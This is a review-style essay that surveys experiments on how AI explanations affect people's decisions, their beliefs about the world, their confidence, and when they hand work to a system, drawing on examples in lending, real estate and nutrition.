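Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. Their example is a system that predicts whether a maze has a path to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is quicker than finding one, so the person and the system can succeed together even if the system makes more mistakes than the person would.

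In a large class of puzzles called NP-complete problems, finding a solution may take exponentially long, but checking a proposed one is fast. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points share a colour.

An explanation can make an answer easier to check without fully verifying it. A drawing of 90% of the path through a maze would still save most of the work, and making checking easier may be enough to get people to do it. If the drawn path crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another path might exist. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest one. They expect that a path to the recommended exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. Drawing the shortest path to each exit would make the answer easy to check.

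The form of an explanation matters less than whether it settles the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source saying that Einstein was born in Ulm settles where he was born. If a system calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader learns little, because the same review may end by calling the film terrible, making the answer wrong even though the highlight is plausible. A system can also give a bad reason for a right answer. A person may then reject the answer, and even one who doesn't has to solve the problem from scratch.

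Many decisions can't be fully verified. Two loan applicants with identical files can receive the same recommendation, and one may repay while the other defaults. An explanation of the recommendation can therefore reveal at best a bad reason or a mistake about the file.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that explanations allowed verification in five of these, including the maze task and trivia questions, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people did as well with the system's answers and confidence scores alone, so the explanations may have added nothing. This pattern fits the theory, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. Judges who didn't know the results might have classified some studies differently.

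Guo and colleagues reject the claim that an explanation must verify an answer to be useful. A general warning that the model is often unreliable doesn't verify the answer for a particular applicant, but it could lead the officer to make better use of information the model doesn't have, such as an impression from an interview. They propose measuring how much useful information an explanation could still bring out, given what people already achieve alone. They reanalysed two earlier experiments this way. In one, people were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews, so there was much to gain, and highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations offered them little they hadn't already used, and changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points.

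Highlighting random words in the hotel reviews raised accuracy by 7 points, which is hard to reconcile with any account based on what explanations contain. Readers could not have learned from random words which reviews were fake, so much of the benefit probably had another cause, such as closer reading.

The disagreement is partly about the goal. Fok and Weld ask when a person with an explanation can do better than either the person or the system alone, and they list the fake hotel review study among those where this didn't happen. Guo and colleagues found that an explanation can improve a person's decisions, but the person can still be less accurate than the system.

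### Expecting the system to think as we do

To notice that a system's reasoning is odd, people need some expectation of what normal reasoning looks like. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes that people assume the system will judge a case as they would (belief projection), and that they interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given.

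Their theory covers saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a system's answer. Suppose someone has to guess whether a system labelled a photograph "toaster" or "quill". They begin with their own view of the picture, and then ask how similar the map is to the one they would draw for each label:

chance of a label after seeing the map ∝ chance before × exp(−λ × (1 − similarity))

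Similarity runs from 0 to 1, and λ sets how sharply a poor match counts against a label. In an invented case, a person sees a toaster and thinks there is a 90% chance that the system labeled it "toaster". The map has a similarity of 0.2 to the area they would mark for a toaster and 0.8 to the area they would mark for a quill. If λ is 5, seeing the map lowers the chance of "toaster" to about 31%. The person still sees a toaster, but now thinks the system probably made a mistake.

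Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 30 of which an image classifier had labelled correctly. Participants guessed whether the classifier had picked the true label or a wrong one. Without maps, they expected it to be right 73% of the time. With maps, their accuracy rose by 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong and fell by about 3 points when it was right. To calculate the similarities, the researchers used outlines that other participants had drawn around the areas they considered important for each label.

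For individual photographs, the theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's answers. Some of that correlation comes from people's starting beliefs, which the researchers measured directly, but including the comparison of maps made the predictions significantly more accurate. The theory also accounted for maps that misled people. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people predicted the system's answer less accurately with the map than without it.

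An earlier and larger set of experiments used Bayesian Teaching, a method that chooses example images as explanations. It tests candidate images on a model of the person who will see them and picks those most likely to lead that person to the system's answer. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) compared 66 people who saw such examples and saliency maps with 76 people who saw neither.

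| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the system's right answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Predicted the system's errors | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

The overall figure improved because the system was wrong in two thirds of the cases. At these rates, explanations would improve people's predictions only for systems that are wrong more than about 36% of the time. For a system that is right 80% of the time, like the one in the lending example, the overall figure would fall from about 75% to 72%. Some of the change came from a greater readiness to expect mistakes, since people suspected errors more often both when the system was wrong and when it was right.

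Across all the conditions, with 631 participants, maps helped people predict errors, particularly for familiar things. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, so when the map of a barn highlights the weathervane more than the building, they can guess that the system may have labelled it "flagpole". Well-chosen examples helped people predict right answers, mainly for categories they didn't know well. Without explanations, people were worst at predicting errors on the pictures they found easy, because they assumed that these would be easy for the system too. Maps reduced this effect.

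Belief projection occurs with generative AI as well as image classifiers. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found that people project their own choices onto generative AI about as much as onto other people.

In both sets of image experiments, people predicted an answer they couldn't see, as in Theorem 1. A loan officer, by contrast, sees the recommendation and has to decide whether it is right. The officer may still compare the system's reasons with their own, and distrust a recommendation whose reasons they would never have given. But the comparison won't expose a mistaken belief behind the system's reasons if the officer holds it too.

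### Familiar and unfamiliar subjects

If people need task intuitions to recognize errors, they should resist a faulty system better on subjects they know. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments that compare a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. An app called SafeLimit judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive legally, using facts such as their weight and how many units of alcohol they had drunk. Another, ChemSafe, judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. The cases differed only in their labels. For example, drinking time became exposure time.

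People studied 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation. They then saw 16 new cases without the app, and either predicted its decision or decided for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical. The app was always right in two of the experiments and always wrong in the other two, where its explanations were backwards, implying that drinking less could put someone over the limit.

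| Task | App | Participants | Answers matching the app: alcohol | Answers matching the app: chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the app's decision | Always right | 177 | 66% | 56% |
| Make own decision | Always right | 173 | 63% | 57% |
| Predict the app's decision | Always wrong | 184 | 42% | 52% |
| Make own decision | Always wrong | 186 | 43% | 53% |

When the app was wrong about alcohol, people's answers matched it less than the 50% of the time expected from guessing, so they were relying on what they already knew. This was true even when they were asked to predict the app's decision and had just seen it make 16 mistakes. Celar and Byrne suggest that people continued to believe the app was trying to reach the correct decision and could do so, much as belief projection implies. With chemicals, people had no knowledge of their own to check the app against. They didn't resist its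 errors, but they hardly learned its false rule either.

People's ratings followed the same pattern. They found the app's explanations more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals when the app was right, and less helpful for alcohol when it was wrong. The wording made less difference. In the first experiment, people preferred counterfactuals ("she would have been over the limit if she had drunk more") to plain causes ("she was under the limit because she drank little") but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either. Counterfactuals did improve people's own decisions when the app was right, but the wording had no detectable effect on any measure when it was wrong.

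The backwards explanations may well have revealed that the alcohol app was faulty, since anyone can see that drinking less doesn't put a driver over the limit. Celar and Byrne had chosen cases close to the legal limit, where a wrong decision doesn't look absurd on its own. The experiments can't confirm this, because every participant received explanations. An app that is always wrong is also much easier to distrust than one that is right four times out of five, because people using the second app have to work out which answers to reject.

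## Experiments that measure beliefs about the world before and after

A loan officer who reads a system's reasons every day may keep using them after the bank switches the system off. To test this, researchers have to record what people believe before they see any advice, show them advice with or without reasons, then take the advice away and record their beliefs again. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, did this twice, first with members of the public and then with real-estate professionals.

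### An investment game

In Study 1, 607 people from the online platform Prolific played the investor in a game of trust. In each round the investor had 10 units and could keep them or hand them to a borrower. If the investor kept the money, both players ended with 10. If the investor handed it over, the borrower had 30 and could keep everything, leaving the investor with nothing, or repay, so that both ended with 20. An investor who cares only about expected earnings should invest whenever repayment is more likely than not. The borrowers were real people from an earlier study at a German university, and they had already committed to repaying or not.

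The investor saw ten facts about each borrower. These were scores for five personality traits (such as agreeableness), competitiveness and patience, plus gender and whether the borrower had younger or older siblings. Bauer and colleagues chose facts that do help to predict repayment but about which few people have firm opinions. The game had three stages:

1. Investors judged ten borrowers alone.
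2. They judged 20 new borrowers with the help of a system that predicted whether each would repay. About half of the investors (301) also saw a LIME explanation, with a green or red bar beside each fact. The length of the bar showed how strongly that fact counted for or against repayment.
3. They judged the first ten borrowers again, in a new order and without help.

Nobody learned the outcome of any round until the end. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz write in *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, the supplement to the paper, that they told investors how accurate the system was and that it used only the ten facts on the screen. Investors therefore had no reason to think the system had information they lacked.

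The researchers inferred the weight people gave each fact from how much their willingness to invest rose or fell with it. They then compared how these weights changed in the two groups. Both groups saw predictions from the same system, so the bars can account for any difference between the groups.

Predictions alone made people pay less attention to the facts. The weights shrank by 63.6% on average, although for most individual facts the drop could have been chance. The bars changed the weights in the direction of the system's own reasoning:

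| Trait | What the bars showed | Effect of the bars while visible | Effect after help ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Strong evidence against repayment | +240.0% | +148.6% |
| Patience | Strong evidence for repayment | +94.6% | +59.4% |
| Agreeableness | Almost no effect | −44.7% | No significant change |

Investors who saw the bars also gave 26.8% less weight to the prediction itself, even though both groups guessed that the system was right about 71% of the time.

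In the third stage, people who had seen only predictions weighed the facts much as they had at the start. People who had seen the bars still held competitiveness against borrowers, and counted patience in their favour, more than they had at the start. The change in behaviour was moderate. In the first stage, investors trusted the most competitive borrowers with their money 56.3% of the time. In the third, they did so 54.7% of the time if they had seen only predictions and 44.7% if they had seen the bars.

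The bars had no lasting effect on how investors weighed agreeableness. Investors had begun by giving it more weight than any other trait, but the bars indicated that it hardly mattered. They gave it less weight while the bars were on the screen, then returned to their old habit. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people absorb explanations that fit what they already believe and drop those that don't. A simpler explanation is that a trait that hardly matters gets a very short bar, which people may forget more easily than a long red one. Study 1 can't settle this, because the contrast rests on three traits. The researchers declined to interpret four others, which the two groups may have weighed differently from the start.

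### Why people overruled correct predictions

The explanations made people worse at the game, both while they could see them and afterwards. The table gives the share of decisions that earned the investor the most money.

| | Alone | With help | Alone again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and explanation | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

Much of the damage in the second stage came from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the system predicted that one of them would repay, investors who saw explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for investors who saw only the prediction. For other borrowers, the refusal rates were much closer, at 23% and 19.4%. Almost all the predictions about very competitive borrowers must have been right, because in both groups the share of good decisions in these cases matches the share of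 predictions that investors followed.

Investors who saw a long red bar and marked the borrower down for being competitive were probably double counting, because the system's prediction had already taken competitiveness into account. If it still predicted that a very competitive borrower would repay, the other nine facts must have outweighed that one. A loan officer could make the same mistake by seeing "approve" with "three job changes" listed as a point against the applicant, and rejecting the applicant because of the job changes.

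The explanations also built on an already exaggerated belief. Before any help, investors were 13 percentage points less likely to invest with the most competitive borrowers than with the rest. In fact, 77.4% of the most competitive borrowers repaid, compared with 79.8% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result fits neither of the two main hypotheses about explanations, which both predict that reasons will make people accept correct advice more often. People accepted it less often here because one of the reasons shown pointed away from the advice and persuaded them more than the advice did. A feature attribution nearly always includes a reason like this, whereas a language model's justification of a verdict can omit the opposing points.

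The loss of accuracy also depended on the game. Nearly 80% of the borrowers repaid, so an investor who trusted everyone would have done better than either group, and better than the system, which was right 69.3% of the time. In a game like this, being more suspicious costs people money. The reported rates imply that both groups avoided about 57% of the borrowers who would have kept the money, but people with explanations also turned away more of those who would have repaid. If most borrowers had been dishonest, the same suspicion might have seemed justified.

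### Apartment prices

For Study 2, Bauer and colleagues recruited 153 professionals through a German real-estate association. They had worked in the industry for 13.8 years on average. The participants estimated the asking price per square metre of real apartments, which differed in only three ways: whether they were in Frankfurt or Cologne, whether they had a balcony, and whether the district had few, average or many Green party voters.

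This time the researchers measured beliefs directly. For each of four apartments, the experts set three sliders to show how many euros they thought each attribute added to or took off an average price of €9,600. If an expert added €300 for a balcony and took off €200 for a shortage of Green voters, the estimate on the screen would change to €9,700. The experts also rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

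They then priced eight other apartments. One group worked alone, another saw a system's predictions, and a third saw the predictions with SHAP values in euros for the three attributes. Finally, everyone set the sliders again for the original four apartments, without help. Each estimate within €500 of the real asking price earned a point, and the ten best scorers won €100 each.

Between the first and second settings, the sliders moved by an average of €166 in the group without aid, €165 in the group with predictions only and €299 in the group with explanations. The €166 is how much people's answers vary when they get no new information. Predictions alone did not increase this variation, while explanations nearly doubled it.

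In principle, the experts who saw only predictions could have worked out much of what the SHAP values contained. If two apartments differ only in the balcony, the gap between their predicted prices shows how much a balcony adds to the system's prediction. An ideal reasoner of the kind Guo and colleagues describe would learn nothing more from being given that figure. The real experts evidently did not make the comparison, so an explanation can teach people something already implicit in the advice.

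To measure how far the experts moved, Bauer and colleagues used a formula that the statistician DeGroot published in 1974:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × explanation

Here *a* is the weight a person keeps on the old belief. Suppose an expert thinks that having many Green voters adds €200 to the price, and the explanation gives €650. The expert stays at €200 if *a* is 1 and adopts €650 if *a* is 0. If *a* is 0.75, the new belief is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 650, or €312.50.

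The researchers estimated the weights on old beliefs and on SHAP values separately instead of forcing them to add up to 1. Experts who saw explanations put about 25 percentage points less weight on their old beliefs and about 25 points more on the SHAP values than the other groups did. Long experience in the industry did not stop them from learning from the system, though they rated their experience in judging asking prices at only 5.7 out of 10.

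### Confirmation bias or reasonable doubt?

Study 2 also tested more directly whether people mainly absorb explanations that confirm their beliefs. Bauer and colleagues counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as the expert's belief, for example if the expert thought that a balcony raised the price and the SHAP value for the balcony was positive. This was true in about half of the cases. The table shows the estimated weight that experts put on the SHAP value when forming their new belief.

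| Confidence in the old belief | Explanation had the opposite sign | Explanation had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| All experts | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Explanations that confirmed experts' existing beliefs had about 50% more influence overall than explanations that contradicted them. Among confident experts, they had about three times the influence, while among experts who were unsure of their beliefs, the difference could have been due to chance. Confidence made experts more resistant to contradicting explanations but no more receptive to confirming ones.

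Bauer and colleagues interpret this pattern as confirmation bias. They argue that someone who follows Bayes' rule would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with an earlier belief. This is true if the person knows how reliable the explanation is, but the experts did not. Someone who is unsure how reliable a source is can reasonably treat a surprising statement as a sign that the source is unreliable. People judged human speakers this way in Tešić and Hahn's experiments.

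A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect can be. An agent is 90% sure that a balcony raises prices. She thinks the system is equally likely to be good or useless. A good system's explanations have the right sign 90% of the time, and a useless system's are right half the time. If the explanation agrees with her, the chance that the system is good rises from 50% to 62%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 26%, and she should give the explanation much less weight. If she had been only 60% sure about balconies, the two figures would be 54% and 46%, so agreement would hardly matter. Rational doubt about the system therefore produces the pattern in the table, including the role of confidence, without any bias.

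The two interpretations predict different effects on the agent's other beliefs. If she has come to doubt the system because of what it showed about balconies, she would also pay less attention to its figures for Green voters, even when she agrees with them. If she is protecting a favourite belief, she would reject the balcony figure and accept the rest. Bauer and colleagues analysed each belief separately, so their results can't show which interpretation is correct.

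Memory could also produce part of the pattern. An expert who sets the same slider twice may remember having moved it to the right but not how far. The second setting will then tend to end up closer to explanations that also point to the right, even if the expert learned nothing from them. The groups that saw no explanations would be a good check on this, but the test for confirmation bias covers only the group that saw them.

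Even at face value, the estimates imply that people took some account of explanations they disagreed with. Suppose the SHAP value is +€650. If we leave out the other terms in the statistical model, an expert who started at −€200 would end at about +€100, and one who started at +€200 would end at about +€400. The first expert gave the explanation less weight but moved further (€300 rather than €200) because they started further from the SHAP value. Confident experts would have moved about equally far in both cases (roughly €195 and €190).

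A much larger data set on advice without explanations shows the same thing. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated how likely each person pictured was to be over 21. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", the way a source arrives at what it reports.) An AI assistant then said "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and people could revise their estimate. They hardly changed it when the recommendation matched a strong opinion, but when the recommendation contradicted a strong opinion, they changed it more than they did when they had been unsure.

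People who were simply protecting their beliefs would not behave like this. The pattern doesn't rule out confirmation bias in Study 2, because someone who is already 95% sure has little room to move further in the same direction, and because these people saw no reasons. Kovach and colleagues also point out that when people don't know how a source works, there is no single correct amount for them to move. But the half of their participants who learned how accurate the assistant was and how often it gave each recommendation behaved in much the same way.

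Written answers can be harder to interpret than SHAP values, which leave no doubt about the direction they support. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), which measured people's opinions before and after they read an AI system's answer, found a noticeable gap between the position the system took and the position people thought it took. It also reports that people's beliefs did not change at all in 22.1% of cases. If a researcher measures only how far beliefs moved, someone who misread an answer as agreement may look stubborn.

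### Carrying a belief to another city

At the end of Study 2, each expert priced one more apartment without help, this time in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The system had no data from Chemnitz, and the researchers had told the experts that its explanations described Germany's seven major cities.

In Frankfurt and Cologne, the SHAP values had shown that many Green voters added about €652 per square metre and few took off about €613. The experts who had seen those figures applied the idea to Chemnitz:

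| Average estimate for Chemnitz | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
| Prediction only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| Prediction and explanation | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

The gap in the last row is more than twice the €1,265 that the system had assigned to the same difference in the big cities. Its exact size is uncertain because each expert priced only one apartment, so an average in this table may rest on fewer than 20 people, and the result for districts with many Green voters was only borderline statistically significant. But the effect came mainly from the experts whose beliefs about Green voters had changed most during the study, which supports the idea that they were applying something they had learned.

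They were not clearly wrong to do so. Someone who learns that Green-voting districts are expensive in two cities has some reason to expect the same in a third. Bauer and colleagues consider this an overgeneralization, because the best predictors of price in Chemnitz differ considerably from those in Frankfurt and Cologne. Yet the three groups' estimates for Chemnitz did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experiment shows that a belief can spread to decisions made without an AI system, but not that this did any harm.

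Bauer and colleagues discuss a more worrying possibility in hiring. If explanations sometimes show that a system counted being a woman against an applicant, recruiters who already think women are less productive may become more certain of it, and apply that belief when hiring for jobs where they have no such system. Recruiters who don't think so may not change their minds, so the two groups' beliefs would differ even more.

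### Mistaking a prediction for a cause

The €652 figure describes how a prediction changes with the number of Green voters. It doesn't show that Green voters make apartments expensive. They may prefer districts that were already expensive, or Green voters and high prices may both be linked to something else, such as being close to the centre. Most prediction systems learn only which things occur together, but people may read an explanation as an account of causes.

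Counterfactual explanations seem especially likely to cause this confusion, since people also use "if you had done that, this would have happened" to talk about causes. Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested this in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* by asking 93 participants to consider nine facts about Tom, an imaginary friend who wants a higher salary. Some facts could plausibly raise his pay, such as having an advanced degree. Others were more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse, and a few had little to do with it, such as owning an office plant.

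One group simply answered questions about these facts. Another group also read that an AI system had used them to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The last group read an explanation for each fact as well, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Everyone then gave two ratings from 0 to 100:

- Would you expect people with an office plant to have a higher salary?
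- Would you recommend that Tom buy one in the hope of increasing his salary?

The first question is about prediction and the second is about causes. Learning that the system used a fact made people rate that fact as a better predictor, and the explanations did not raise the rating further. But the explanations made people more willing to recommend that Tom act on the fact. This increase was small overall and appeared for nearly every fact except an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already recommended strongly.

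Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and found the same effect. They also gave half of the participants a note saying that AI systems learn correlations and that correlation is not causation. Among those who got the note, people who had read explanations were no more willing to recommend the actions than people who had seen only the prediction. A short warning may therefore remove much of the explanations' effect, at least when people are reminded of it just before they answer, as these participants were.

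These experiments have no "before" measurement, so the evidence comes from comparing groups. Participants also answered straight after reading a sentence that linked the office plant to a higher predicted salary, so some may have been advising Tom on how to raise the prediction rather than his actual salary. In a real loan application, a change that improves the prediction can fail to improve the applicant's ability to repay. An applicant who reads that a higher income would have reversed a rejection may reasonably try to earn more, but one who reads the same about a new phone may spend money on a phone that does nothing to help them repay.

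### Learning facts from an explanation

The beliefs discussed so far were hard for researchers to mark as right or wrong. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) instead looked at plain facts about food. People saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat.

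Each fact came up in three questions, mixed in with questions about other facts. The first showed what the person already knew. The second came with some form of help. The third, without help, showed whether the person had learned the fact. In two comparison conditions, people answered the second question without AI help and were then told whether they were right, either with or without a one-line explanation.

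A simulated "Meal Assistant" provided the AI help, which each of the three experiments presented differently. In the first, people saw a recommendation and an explanation before they answered. In the second, they answered first, saw both, and could then change their answer. In the third, they saw the explanation but no recommendation. For example, they might read that avocados are a significant source of fat and have to work out for themselves which meal this favoured.

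The researchers measured improvement as a share of the possible gain. Someone who goes from 50% to 60% correct scores 0.2, because they gained 10 of a possible 50 percentage points.

| What people saw from the assistant | Participants | Gain with help | Gain afterwards | Gain afterwards: told only right or wrong | Gain afterwards: told right or wrong, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.341 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
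| Own answer first, then both | 268 | 0.391 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.422 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of help improved people's answers at the time, but people who received a recommendation did no better afterwards than people who had only been told whether they were right. Only those who had to draw the conclusion themselves learned from the assistant, and they learned about as much as people who got an explanation with feedback. The result held when the third experiment was repeated with new participants.

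Gajos and Mamykina think the reason is effort. A person who already has the answer can act on it without thinking about the explanation. If this is right, the result of the second experiment is surprising, because people who have committed to an answer ought to be curious about why the system disagrees. They may simply have accepted or rejected the recommendation. Asking people for a first answer, as experiments that measure RAIR and RSR do, evidently doesn't guarantee that they study the explanation.

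The evidence for this account is indirect. Separate experiments tested explanations with and without a recommendation, so people were not randomly assigned to one or the other. The screen also differed, with green arrows pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended answer in the others. People who said they enjoy hard thinking gained more from explanations alone (0.388) than people who enjoy it less (0.255), as one would expect if effort matters.

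The assistant was also always right. Leaving out the recommendation might protect people from a wrong answer, because they would have to reach it themselves, or it might make a false explanation more convincing, because they would have put work into it. The second possibility is a concern because, in experiments Koehler reviewed, people became more confident in claims after explaining them.

Repetition may explain why the real-estate experts in Study 2, unlike the participants in the nutrition experiments, learned when they saw a prediction and an explanation together. The experts saw figures for the same three attributes on eight apartments in a row and then answered questions about those attributes. In the nutrition experiments, the assistant explained each fact only once. A loan officer's work is more like the apartment task, because the same few factors come up in file after file.

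Other designs may get people to think without hiding the answer. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had a program predict which answer a person was likely to choose and then explain why the system's answer was better. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's later unaided decisions more than explanations that only justified the system's answer, and decisions made with help were no less accurate. Readers who see their own likely mistake can compare it with the system's reasoning, even when the recommendation is also shown.

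### Wrong reasons and missing feedback

People can also learn false things from explanations. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to identify the architectural styles of buildings. Some had no help, some had advice alone, and others had advice with a correct or an incorrect explanation. People given incorrect explanations did worse when they later had to do the task alone, even when the advice had been right. Their descriptions of their reasoning also showed that they had picked up faulty rules.

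Measures of accepted and rejected advice can't detect this form of harm. A person who follows right advice for a wrong reason counts as a success at the time, and the damage appears only in later cases. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cautions that experiments with incorrect explanations may reveal changes in trust or reliance instead of changes in understanding. That objection is fair for results obtained while people can still see the advice, but it applies less to what they do afterwards, when they no longer have advice to rely on.

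*When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), an experiment on hiring, suggests that advice can change beliefs even when it comes without reasons, whereas Bauer and colleagues found that predictions alone had no lasting effect. Kuhl and Bush's participants chose between job candidates before, during and after working with a biased system. Afterwards, people who had seen only recommendations made choices that followed the system's bias, while people who had also seen counterfactual explanations did not. Only 8 of the 294 participants noticed the bias, so most of those who resisted it can't have been deliberately correcting for it.

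The results may differ because one pattern was easier to pick up than the other. People can learn from examples that a system favours one kind of candidate, but ten facts about a borrower combine in ways that are hard to see without the bars. Bauer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations are how systems change beliefs is therefore probably too strong. Explanations matter most when people could not work out from the advice alone what the system had learned.

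None of these experiments followed people for long. Study 1 took about 27 minutes, and Gajos and Mamykina tested learning within a single quiz. A change seen at the end of a session could fade by the next morning, or daily use could strengthen it.

While they worked, people in Bauer and colleagues' studies also received no feedback on how their decisions had turned out, so they couldn't discover that competitive borrowers usually repay. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a survey that found such feedback in only 6 of 124 studies of decisions made with AI. The paper's own comparison of past experiments found that feedback was associated with better joint performance by people and systems when the systems gave explanations, but had no clear association with performance when they didn't. The estimate is imprecise, and experiments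 with feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the pattern makes sense if feedback teaches people which reasons to trust.

Bauer and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that feedback on many real decisions arrives late, or only for some cases. For example, a loan officer who has wrongly learned to distrust a certain kind of applicant rejects them, and so never sees the repayments that would correct the belief.

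## Experiments that measure confidence in oneself and trust in the system

When a loan officer disagrees with a system, the sensible choice depends on how likely each is to be right. The officer therefore has to judge the quality of their own thinking, which psychologists call metacognition. The officer can't yet know whether the borrower will repay, so their confidence comes from signs such as how easily a verdict came to mind and whether anything in the file seemed odd. Forming this sense of confidence is called monitoring, and acting on it is called control. A confident officer signs the form, while a doubtful one rereads the file, asks a colleague or leaves the case to the system.

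Control works well only when confidence is a good guide to performance. Suppose the officer judges three applications and gets two right. If they expected to get two right, their confidence is well calibrated. But if they felt sure about the wrong verdict and one of the correct ones, and unsure about the other correct one, their confidence would not help them find the mistake. Psychologists call this poor resolution. Metacognitive accuracy requires both calibration and resolution.

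### Deciding which cases to hand over

Von Zahn and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, tested whether explanations can improve metacognitive accuracy. For each case, participants either made the prediction themselves or handed it over to a system, whose predictions they never saw while they worked. Before they started, everyone saw three example cases with the system's predictions. Half of them also saw SHAP-based graphs of how each fact, such as living space, affected the system's predictions in general.

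In Study 1, each of 149 German estate agents priced four apartments. A price counted as right if it was within 10% of the real listing price. The agents first estimated how often they and the system would be right, and got no feedback until the end.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share of own prices right | 54.2% | 43.7% |
| Actual share of own prices right | 10.8% | 14.4% |
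| Expected share of system's prices right | 63.8% | 68.7% |
| Apartments handed over | 41% | 54% |
| Average error, apartments kept | €477,712 | €289,856 |
| Average error, apartments handed over | €130,366 | €91,992 |
| Average error, all apartments | €335,426 | €183,929 |

The explanation cut the agents' overconfidence from 43.3 to 29.3 percentage points by lowering their expectations of their own performance. The small difference in how well they priced apartments could be due to chance, as could the difference in what they expected of the system. Most of the extra apartments they handed over were in Munich and Berlin. The graphs showed that the effect of these locations on the predicted price varied widely, which agents may have taken as a sign that such apartments are hard to price.

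The average error fell to about €184,000. It would have fallen only to about €290,000 if the agents had handed over more apartments but chosen them no better, so they probably also chose better. To check whether they had instead learned from the graphs how to price apartments, von Zahn and colleagues had each agent decide whether to hand over one apartment before seeing any facts about it. Agents could not choose wisely there, and the explanation did not make them better at pricing the apartments they kept. This check is imprecise because it rests on one apartment per agent. Still, the agents also weighed the facts much as before, unlike the participants in Bauer and colleagues' experiments, whose beliefs about the world changed.

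Even the agents who saw the explanation would have done better if they had delegated every apartment to the system, whose average error on its own was €113,524. In this task, any explanation that made agents doubt themselves would have helped, even if they doubted themselves about the wrong apartments.

Study 2 therefore measured resolution as well. Von Zahn and colleagues recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and analysed the 152 who passed the attention checks. Each person assessed 30 real loans between private individuals, knowing that half of the borrowers had defaulted, and rated their confidence for every loan. A loan counted as easy if at least 70% of an earlier group, who had assessed the same loans without help, had judged it correctly.

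| | Easy loans | Hard loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the earlier group | 80.5% | 46.2% |
| Confidence without explanation | 69.8% | 67.5% |
| Confidence with explanation | 66.2% | 61.0% |

Without an explanation, people were only 2.3 points less confident about hard loans than about easy ones. The explanation widened this difference to 5.2 points, still far short of the 34-point difference in accuracy. Average overconfidence fell from 11.8 to 4.2 points. People handed over 59.1% of the loans to the system instead of 53.5%, and the share of correct predictions, counting both theirs and the system's, rose from 63.2% to 66%. The increase in handovers was statistically significant only for hard loans.

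The explanation also lowered justified confidence. People already underrated themselves on easy loans by about 11 points, and the explanation widened that gap to about 14. This did little measurable harm in the experiment, but an experienced loan officer who judges most files well has more justified confidence to lose. Von Zahn and colleagues warn that such experts may become too cautious, or hand over work they do well and stop learning from it.

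### Why a different logic lowers confidence

Von Zahn and colleagues give the example of a loan officer who learns from a system's explanation that it puts considerable weight on whether an applicant is a new client. She had thought this unimportant, so she begins to wonder whether she judges new clients badly, and hands their applications to the system. If the system had used the same factors as she did, its explanation would have given her no reason to reconsider.

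To test this account, the researchers asked people in Study 2 to rate from 1 to 7 how similar the system's approach was to their own. Among those who had seen the explanation, people who answered 6 or 7 were about as confident as people who had seen no explanation. Those who answered 5 or lower were less confident, especially about hard loans. This supports the account, but the researchers did not control how far the system's logic differed from each person's, and people who notice such differences may be more willing to question themselves. The cut-off also counts people who answered 5 as seeing a difference, although they mostly agreed that the approaches were similar.

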